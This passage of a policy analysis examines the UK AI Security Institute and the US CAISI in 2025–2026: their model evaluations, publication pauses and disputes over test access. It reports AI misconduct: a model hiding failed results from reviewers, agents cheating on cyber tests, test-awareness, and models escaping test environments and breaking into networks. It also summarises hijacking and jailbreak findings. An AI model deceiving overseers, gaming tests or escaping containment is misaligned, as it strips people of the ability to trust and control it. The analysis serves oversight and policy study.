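The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, were much blunter in their four-page letter to Burnham dated 29 November. They wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing serious harm. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

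They argue that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which could speed up progress and leave people less time to assess each new system. They also argue that the people who supervise this work may become less able to follow it. The first claim rests partly on figures from the companies, such as Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

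The institute also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it checked transcripts for safety violations that the institute already knew about, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In 85% of runs, it suspected that it was being tested. The rise from 19% to 51% is surprising because a reviewer with more information should do better. Perhaps the written reasoning made bad behaviour look justified. Whatever the cause, the rise is a bad sign for any company that plans to have AI systems supervise one another.

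Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and quoted from it in Parliament the next day. He called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 group of major economies meets in Miami in December.

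The government had renamed the institute for "security", but the institute's gravest public warning was about loss of control, the risk that Kyle's press release had left out. The directors stayed within their mandate, because Kyle had kept the risk in the institute's brief in his other texts. By 2026 the distinction between security and control had also become less useful. An unauthorised cyber-attack by a model is both a security problem for the victim and a control problem for the developer, and the institute needs much the same specialists to study both.

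However, the letter is weaker evidence about the renaming's effect than it seems, because almost any competent testing body might have written something similar that month. AI agents had by then caused a series of public incidents, and a strong warning was useful to a prime minister who was about to lead the G20. The institute's work in spring 2025 is better evidence. Within three months of the renaming, it published its approach to loss of control, its first study of control measures and RepliBench, at a time when the Paris summit had just made "safety" unfashionable and few politicians were asking for such research.

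### Is testing without legal powers false comfort?

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that the institute does harm. People who hear that the government has tested a model may assume that somebody would have stopped its release if it were dangerous, but nobody in Britain has the power to stop a release. The government has encouraged that assumption by presenting the institute's work as "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development" in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

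The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a milder version of this argument in November 2026. It called the institute's work invaluable but listed ten gaps in the system around it. For example, companies have no general duty to report incidents or to produce evidence of safety before release, and the government cannot halt a deployment. The institute's access to models is also fragile. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the White House asked American developers in September to withhold new models from the institute, then reversed the request in October.

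The institute defends its cooperation with developers as a way to get problems fixed. When the Trends Report came out, Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute works directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before a system is widely used (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). In October 2024 the institute had also argued that state testers can draw on national security information that private testers lack. A company might be less willing to let state testers search freely for flaws if each discovery could lead to a penalty. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes the related point that becoming a regulator would threaten the institute's standing as a trusted, independent technical body.

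The vulnerabilities that the institute has found in unreleased models support part of this defence. Jailbreaks also became harder to find while it was testing, though companies had their own reasons to improve their safeguards and might have done so anyway. The institute itself is unlikely to have given the public false comfort, because it has said that it could break every system's safeguards, that models cheat in its cyber tests and that nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend. Ministers who cite the tests as proof of responsibility are more likely to have done so.

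But the defence is only a reason for the institute itself not to be the regulator, not for Britain to have no regulator at all. The Tony Blair Institute, which wants to keep the safety institute out of that role, favours a law on frontier AI that leaves the technical details to competent authorities. However, a regulator would want to see what the safety institute finds. If the institute has to hand over every flaw, companies may become as guarded with it as with the regulator. If it keeps some findings confidential, the regulator may approve a model that government scientists already know to be unsafe.

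## Did the US center keep working on frontier risks?

The US center kept testing models for frontier risks after June 2025, and in 2026 it addressed loss of control more directly than its six tasks required. But every evaluation it has published under its new names is of a Chinese model. In June 2026 Trump administration officials also told it to pause its public reports, so outsiders know little about its tests of American models.

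### Company agreements and the taskforce

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. That November the institute set up an interagency taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which gave it access to specialists it could not afford to hire. The Department of Energy brought in ten national laboratories, and the Defense Department brought in the NSA and its own AI office. According to NIST, the members would share expertise and equipment, design tests together and run joint risk assessments.

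Both arrangements survived the renaming. NIST named six departments and agencies when it announced the taskforce, and by May 2026 there were more than ten. The larger membership doesn't necessarily mean that the taskforce tested more models.

In December 2025 CAISI wrote that leading companies were still working with it voluntarily to evaluate their most capable models before deployment. By March 2026 some had gone further and waived their terms of service for government testers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on a Chinese model, provides firmer evidence of this cooperation. For comparison, the center ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. Developers add these protections around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and leave them on in the public versions. So thirteen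 months after the renaming, both companies were almost certainly still giving the center a kind of access that ordinary customers don't get.

By May 2026 the center had also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, and another with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. NIST says the second agreement supports evaluating AI when agencies buy it, so it has more to do with adoption than with frontier risks.

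Outsiders now have more trouble checking what the companies have promised. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited press reports that the center had removed documentation of its testing agreements, and asked why.

### Four evaluations of Chinese models

The center published four evaluations of its own between September 2025 and July 2026, which differ a good deal in what they cover. It also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute.

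| Model and date of publication | General and cyber abilities | Hijacking and jailbreaks | Chinese censorship | Cost or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, R1 and R1-0528 (30 September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (12 December 2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1 May 2026) | Yes | No | No | Cost |
| GLM-5.2 (17 July 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

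The center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, not through the company's online service. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. An agent is "hijacked" when it obeys instructions that somebody has hidden in material it reads, such as an email, instead of obeying its user. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow such instructions. When the testers used jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

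NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presented DeepSeek as behind on performance, cost, security and adoption, which suited an administration promoting American AI. The later evaluations were less convenient for the administration. In 2025 the center found one American model 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI 2026). The center had also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that favored American companies.

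CAISI measured censorship by asking a model questions and counting how many Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers matched. It put the figure for Kimi K2 Thinking at about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. Neither evaluation published in 2026 includes this measurement, although the AI Action Plan had asked for it. Khanna complained about the omission in August, but it began with the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation in May, before the reported pause in publication.

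### The GLM-5.2 assessment step by step

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. The center wanted to know how capable the model was, how easily an attacker could hijack it and how readily it would help with dangerous tasks.

To measure ability, the center combined results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

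pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

The center rates models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May it rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

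Like the British institute, the center measures a model's lag in months by matching it to an older model. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. On a separate scale for cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months. The British institute also found a four-month lag on its own short cyber tasks.

The scores behind these estimates, in per cent, show where the models differ:

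| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser's code) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
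| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the models. PortBench separates them much better, and the center has kept its tasks private so developers cannot train on them. The center's software results are also a good argument for having a government tester. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test of its own.

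ExploitBench comes closest to a real threat. The tester gives the model a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine that has a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark covers 41 flaws, and a model earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice. GLM-5.2 earned about a fifth of the available points.

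The center called GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. The qualifier is needed because GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is within the margin of error on most of their shared benchmarks, and it scored slightly lower on PortBench. Yet the center matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5, an American model about four months older than GPT-5.2. Small differences in scores or in the choice of benchmarks can evidently change the estimated lag by months.

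GLM-5.2 did better on security than earlier Chinese models. The center placed it in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, none of which succeeded. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. However, this second test involved only one malicious task.

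GLM-5.2's safeguards were inconsistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, such as requests for help with sabotage, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for an attack without stating a malicious purpose. The second result matters more because criminals can leave their intentions out of a request.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. The center scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not accuracy. A fluent but wrong answer would count as dangerous, so the result measures willingness to help and cannot show that GLM-5.2 would be useful to someone making a pathogen.

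The design of the safeguards comparison also favours the American models. The center tested them with all their filters on and GLM-5.2 with none added, as each would reach its users. This fairly compares the risk to the public, but not how carefully each company trained its model. Testing an American open-weight model as well would have been useful, and the center had included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in its 2025 tests of DeepSeek. Users can also remove the refusals from any open-weight model. The center did not try this, so it treats its findings on misuse as a lower bound.

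The assessment covers neither chemical weapons nor whether GLM-5.2 would act against its operator's wishes. It does include Z.ai's revenue and stock-market value, which are more useful for tracking an economic competitor than for assessing frontier risks.

### Cheating in agent evaluations

All these scores are valid only if the model did not cheat. An agent cheats when it gets credit for a task without using the skill that the test is meant to measure, for example by looking up the solution to a hacking puzzle. The center published a post about this, "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", on its research blog. The British institute had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

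Cheating could distort the center's comparisons between countries as well as individual scores. If American models were better at finding shortcuts, the tests would exaggerate their lead. The center checks each PortBench program with hidden tests, which gives some protection. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public, so a model could have seen relevant material in training.

Cheating is also a safety problem, because a model that cheats to reach its goal may break out of a test for the same reason. Khanna wrote that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet that August. He quoted the researcher who reported the escape as saying that the model pursued a goal "by any means necessary" and lacked guardrails against either cheating or escaping.

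### Do American models get the same scrutiny?

In late 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on pre-release versions of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST lists both reports, but it lists no evaluation since June 2025 that focuses mainly on an American model.

The center's evaluations of Chinese models include American models as points of comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the points on ExploitBench, nearly three times GLM-5.2's share. That is arguably the most alarming number in the document, but it appears in an appendix. The center used it to show how far behind China was and did not discuss what it means for the public.

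The British institute has published unfavourable findings about named American models, including GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations, although it also depends on the companies' goodwill. This weakens one possible defence of the US center, that access is voluntary and a company may withdraw it after an embarrassing report. The US center can also keep its tests more private than most bodies can, since it can share them with the intelligence agencies. It could publish a short summary and leave the details classified.

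Letters from Khanna and other politicians have mostly pushed the center away from frontier risks. Khanna asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and a letter from Senator Budd's office praised its public work on Chinese models.

### The center's place in the June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second testing system. The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design two things:

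- A classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- A voluntary framework in which developers can show such models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

Trump did not name the center in the order. The center can contribute through the director of NIST, whom the three agencies must consult as the commerce secretary's representative while they design the system. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that the earlier May draft did not include the commerce secretary in the consultation. That draft also allowed the government up to 90 days of access.

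The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered. The order's list of officials to consult on that decision does not include the commerce secretary or NIST. The center may therefore help design the test but have no say in which models pass the threshold, unless the director or the listed officials choose to involve it.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. Their objection was reasonable for cyber-security. The NSA has secure facilities and deep expertise in hacking, but the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, reported that CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump and had no Senate-confirmed leader. The order's classified process covers only cyber abilities, so it did not replace the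 center's work on biology and chemistry.

The public has learned little about how the framework operates. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* criticized the lack of a public definition of a covered frontier model and of published criteria for choosing trusted partners. It also objected that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centers assess the standards and that NIST publish the criteria for partners.

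Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed threshold for hacking ability could help a developer stay just below it. Keeping the criteria for trusted partners secret is harder to justify, because a hospital or power company cannot tell whether it qualifies for early access, or complain if a better-connected rival gets access first.

The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, but ten days after signing it, the administration intervened much more forcefully. On 12 June the Commerce Department, the center's parent agency, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. Five Democratic senators recount this in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They say the department cited an undisclosed security concern, later described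 as a narrow jailbreak finding. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June.

Finding jailbreaks is part of the center's job, so it may have supplied or checked the evidence for the government's most drastic action against an American AI model. It may also have had no role. On 3 August the senators asked the administration which agencies evaluate a model's risks and decide on restrictions, and named the center among those whose role they wanted explained.

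### What did the center stop publishing?

Press reports that the center has stopped publishing its research seem to conflict with the documents on NIST's website, but the order of events explains most of the discrepancy.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The center publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports that officials have told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews |
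| 26 June | Senator Budd, a Republican, asks the White House to allow publication where possible |
| 17 July | NIST releases the GLM-5.2 assessment |
| Late July | The center and the British institute publish a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 |
| 13 August | Khanna asks why the center has been blocked from publishing reports |
| 16 October | The center, the NSA and CISA publish guidance on incidents |
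| 8 November | ABC News carries an Associated Press story saying that the center "has stopped publishing its research" |
| 24 November | The center publishes draft guidance on measuring uplift |

Gizmodo's summary describes the June instruction as a pause while the administration put the new order into effect, and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave it. The pause either ended within 38 days or had exceptions, since the GLM-5.2 assessment came out on 17 July. (Its cover is dated 8 July, but the text quotes Z.ai's stock-market value on the 17th, so it was still being edited that day.) Both July reports were about Chinese models, which would fit an exception for foreign competitors, but no official has confirmed one.

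Reports on individual models did stop after July. NIST's list of AI news contains no new model evaluation between August and early December. This gap alone is weaker evidence of a pause than it seems, because the center also published no evaluations for 20 weeks between December 2025 and May 2026, before anyone reported a pause. The June instruction makes the more recent gap suspicious.

The Associated Press was therefore broadly right about the center's model evaluations, but wrong if it meant everything the center writes. The center released its guidance on incidents three weeks before the AP story and the uplift draft two weeks after it.

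The officials were reportedly worried that criminals could use models such as Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and a detailed public report could show criminals which model to try. Budd argued that published findings also help outside researchers and companies spot dangers. He wanted the NSA and the center to work together, with the NSA providing expertise on secret matters and the center conducting its research as openly as possible. This division makes sense, but it depends on someone being willing to release the unclassified part.

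### Guidance on incidents and uplift

The October guidance is the center's most direct work on loss of control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's rules, security measures or oversight. Cases where an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving do not count, because the agent is then following somebody's instructions. The definition separates loss of control from misuse more clearly than anything in Lutnick's six tasks.

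The ten practices range from preparation to reporting. Developers should give agents only the access they need, block ways for them to copy their own parameters, and be able to shut them down quickly. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes often. After an incident, developers should preserve the evidence, strengthen containment before restarting the agent, notify the government, and share information publicly. The guidance also covers near misses.

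The senators' letter describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into another organisation's network, without instructions to do so. However, the guidance sets no penalty for companies that ignore its practices.

The November draft deals with uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. An evaluator might split volunteers at random into two groups, give the model to only one, and compare how well they complete a task. Measuring uplift matters especially for biological weapons, because a model that can recite facts about viruses may still add little to what a search engine provides. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

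Uplift studies can also measure whether AI makes an accountant faster. In its December 2025 list of projects, the center described them as a way to measure productivity, which the Action Plan had called for. The draft could improve tests for frontier risks, but it does not show that the center has run more of them.

The guide belongs to a series on how to test AI properly. Early in 2026 the center had sought comments on another draft, about automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents that draft as a way to make results more valid and easier to reproduce. Such guides attract little political attention, which may be why the center kept publishing them but not the model reports.

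### Secret work, or work on competitors?

Some of the center's work on frontier risks is not public. In December 2025 it was recruiting people to evaluate what AI's abilities in chemistry and biology mean for national security. Yet its two evaluations from 2026 test ability in those subjects only with general science questions, and the sensitive biology test in the GLM-5.2 assessment measures willingness to answer. The center also had versions of American models without their usual filters. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's reporting, officials expected the center to keep evaluating models internally and with other agencies after the June instruction.

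It is less clear whether that work grew. The taskforce gained members and the companies gave the center more access, but the center's budget had not grown since 2024. The new cyber process could increase the government's total testing but take work away from the center.

Testing a Chinese model is often work on frontier risks. GLM-5.2, for example, is available to any criminal with enough computing power, and Americans need to know that it will help to build an attack on a browser. The rival view, that assessing competitors displaced work on frontier risks, is therefore too simple, although it fits the published record and the center's own priorities for 2026. The clearer evidence of displacement is that the center has published nothing since June 2025 on whether a new American model might deceive its operators or resist control, even though American companies build the most capable models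 and had some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

The center most likely kept testing American models privately for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and spent much of its limited public effort on China. Its work on loss of control grew, but mainly as advice to developers. The administration could make this much easier to judge, without disclosing anything useful to an attacker, by publishing how many American models the center tested each year, for which risks, and whether developers fixed the problems it found before releasing the models.

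## What happened to cooperation between the two bodies and with other countries?

The British and American bodies still work together, but they have not published a joint evaluation of an American model since December 2024. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had examined them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which both countries helped found, has dropped "safety" from its name and continues with Britain as coordinator.

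### The 2024 memorandum and the first joint tests

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the memorandum added detail to the two governments' announcement the previous November that their new institutes would work together. Donelan's statement to MPs, the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), describes the aim as an "interoperable" programme in which each institute could build on the other's work. The first joint activity she listed was a shared approach to evaluating models.

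The institutes first tested a model together in autumn 2024, when they evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. They published their findings four weeks later, on 19 November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

"Joint" overstates how closely the two institutes worked together when they tested Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the work as parallel testing, in which each institute ran its own "separate but complementary tests". The tests covered biology, hacking, software and the model's safeguards, but the institutes released only the American results for biology. To measure the safeguards, the US institute had an AI model grade Sonnet's replies automatically.

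In December the two institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The British institute tested o1's software skills by running it as an agent. To show how much o1 had improved, the institutes compared it with two older OpenAI models and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to NIST. They gave OpenAI their findings before the release.

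The scores are now only of historical interest, but the method is still worth understanding. Two teams that design their own tests are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a danger that both find is probably real. Together they can also test more than a single team could. But neither team repeats the other's test, so a faulty score in one half of the report could easily go unnoticed. A fully shared test would catch more of these errors, but the institutes would have to agree on the tasks and the scoring first, which is presumably why Donelan put a common approach at the top of her list.

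### Joint work since the renamings

The two governments restated the partnership in September 2025, when they signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, an agreement on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* lists the partnership between the institutes last among its AI projects, after exports, infrastructure and worker training. The institutes were to pursue "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" by improving the measurement of AI models, helping to develop standards, studying the most advanced models and exchanging staff.

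In the 2024 memorandum the two countries described their goals as "AI safety", but the new clause doesn't use the word. The White House acknowledged the change in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), which says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The practical tasks changed less than the purpose, since the institutes could run much the same tests for the old purpose and the new one.

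| Date | Joint work | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | Testing and strengthening the safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | An update from the UK institute; accounts by the two companies |
| From December 2025 | Common evaluation practices, through the renamed International Network | A list of key practices and open questions; a best-practice document |
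| July 2026 | Assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 | A preliminary assessment by both bodies |

For the safeguards work, developers gave both governments more access than an ordinary customer would have. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, reports that the UK institute published an update on 13 September 2025 about its partnership with the American center and the "deep system access" that developers had provided. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own accounts of the work. So cooperation on American models continued after both renamings. But the institutes issued no joint report, so outsiders depended heavily on what the companies chose to disclose about their own weaknesses.

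Joint public evaluations resumed in July 2026, 19 months after the o1 report, with the assessment of Kimi K3. This case was politically easier because both governments wanted to know how good Chinese models were, and the results wouldn't embarrass an American company. Neither side has explained why the joint reports on American models stopped. The American center may have lost interest in publishing them, the companies may have objected, or each institute may have found it quicker to publish alone, as the British one often has.

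### The International Network loses "safety"

The US Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two days after the Sonnet report. The network grew out of a statement that governments made in Seoul that May. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Several of their institutes were new, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain often helped other countries set theirs up.

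After a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK institute announced the change on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

The old and new texts differ mainly in the stated purpose of the cooperation. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aimed to "advance AI safety", and hoped to start a new phase of international cooperation. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members commit to "the science of AI measurement and evaluations", a method that could be used to test whether a model helps to build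 a biological weapon or whether it saves a hospital money. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, the AI Security Institute's account of the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, gives trust in AI and its adoption as reasons for the work.

The members may still care about danger. They were technical bodies from the beginning, and ten governments with different laws can realistically agree on testing methods. Such agreement also helps with safety, because if the Japanese and French institutes get different results for the same model, shared methods help them work out whether the model or the test is responsible. However, it is much easier to agree on how to measure a danger than on how much of it to tolerate, and under the new purpose the members leave the harder question to others.

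The British government attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A simpler explanation is that the old name no longer fitted, because neither the British nor the American member still called itself a safety institute. Keeping the Americans in the group was probably also a consideration, though no official document gives it as a reason. If so, giving up the old name was sensible, because a network for testing frontier models would be much less useful without the country where most of them are made.

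The United States stayed in the Network. In early 2026, NIST included the Network's list of key practices among the center's own updates, and the UK institute still listed the United States as a member after the Seoul meeting that July. But the listing is weak evidence of how much the Americans contribute, and it predates the dispute that September.

### Washington goes first

The dispute had a precedent in June 2026, when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent days lobbying for a British exemption from the Commerce Department's ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. American officials indicated that they were more likely to relax the ban for everyone than to exempt Britain. By 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described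 a general policy of keeping the most powerful models from allies.

The voluntary preview in Trump's executive order of 2 June also puts the US government ahead of every other "trusted partner", as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes, so an ally's testers have to wait.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had access. Anthropic offered the model only to approved partners, and it had looser safeguards than the company's public models. The UK institute had good reason to want it because in April the original Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

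The British government was careful not to complain. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with companies "including Anthropic" and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested watching the next launch to see whether the skipped tests were an exception or a policy.

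On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump met Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, at the United Nations the same day. Two days later, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that the request covered the models released that week, which would make Opus 5.5 the second model Anthropic had withheld from the institute in a month.

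Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to ensure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that it did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model. The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg, and neither AI company would comment, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

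The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) writes that the institute could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had privately lobbied for this. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies named in the original request immediately responded to Reuters' questions about it.

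The Politico and Telegraph reports came 17 days apart. This gap is often taken as the length of the interruption, but it only reflects when journalists found out. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the same request, the interruption had lasted about 40 days by 11 October. The terms on which access returned are also unclear. According to the Reuters version, which The Straits Times carried, developers may give the institute models before release without getting into trouble with the administration. This permits companies to share models but doesn't require them to, and it leaves open whether American agencies still get access first.

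### Was the American request reasonable?

The official's security argument has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws endangers every system where those flaws haven't been fixed, and each additional group with access gives spies another place to steal it from. Geoffrey Irving, by then the former chief scientist of the UK institute, told the Guardian that even the AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

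But the argument against sharing a model applies much more strongly to foreign businesses than to a government testing team with long-standing ties to GCHQ. It is also hard to see how having fewer experts examine the models made American systems safer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity than the American center. If the small American team has to finish before the larger British one can start, companies must either delay their releases or launch without the British results.

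The claim that this had always been the policy is also doubtful. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in late August, and for most of the previous two years nobody had reported such a rule. American agencies may already have finished with Astra by then, which would make the two accounts consistent. But neither the British government nor the press seems to have noticed the practice before September, so it was at least applied more strictly from then on.

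### What goodwill is worth

British access depended on the White House as well as on the companies. Nobody has reported that the September request had legal force, but Anthropic appears to have followed it. An American developer has far more to lose by refusing the US government, which had forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, than by refusing a British institute that cannot penalise it.

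Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A legal power to obtain models would help if a company was unwilling to cooperate, but much less if another government blocked access. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so there was no British sale to regulate. If the US government used export controls again, a company could obey British law only by breaking American law, and would almost certainly withdraw from Britain, the smaller market.

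Even so, the September request might have met more resistance if the law had barred OpenAI from selling a model in Britain until the institute had tested it. OpenAI would then have had a commercial reason to press the White House for an exception. Under the voluntary system, the British government had to make the case itself. It failed in June and succeeded in October, though its bargaining power had not obviously changed.

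Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was more pessimistic. He called the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and said that any British AI strategy relying on the institute for more than another two years was "unserious". The October reversal weakens his case only slightly, because the administration restored access in private and could remove it again just as easily. He also overlooks how much of the institute's work doesn't need early access. Whatever the White House decides, the institute can test open-weight models as soon as they come out, study alignment and fund outside researchers. Without early access, however, it would lose the chance to warn a developer before release, which was the main reason for putting a testing body inside government.

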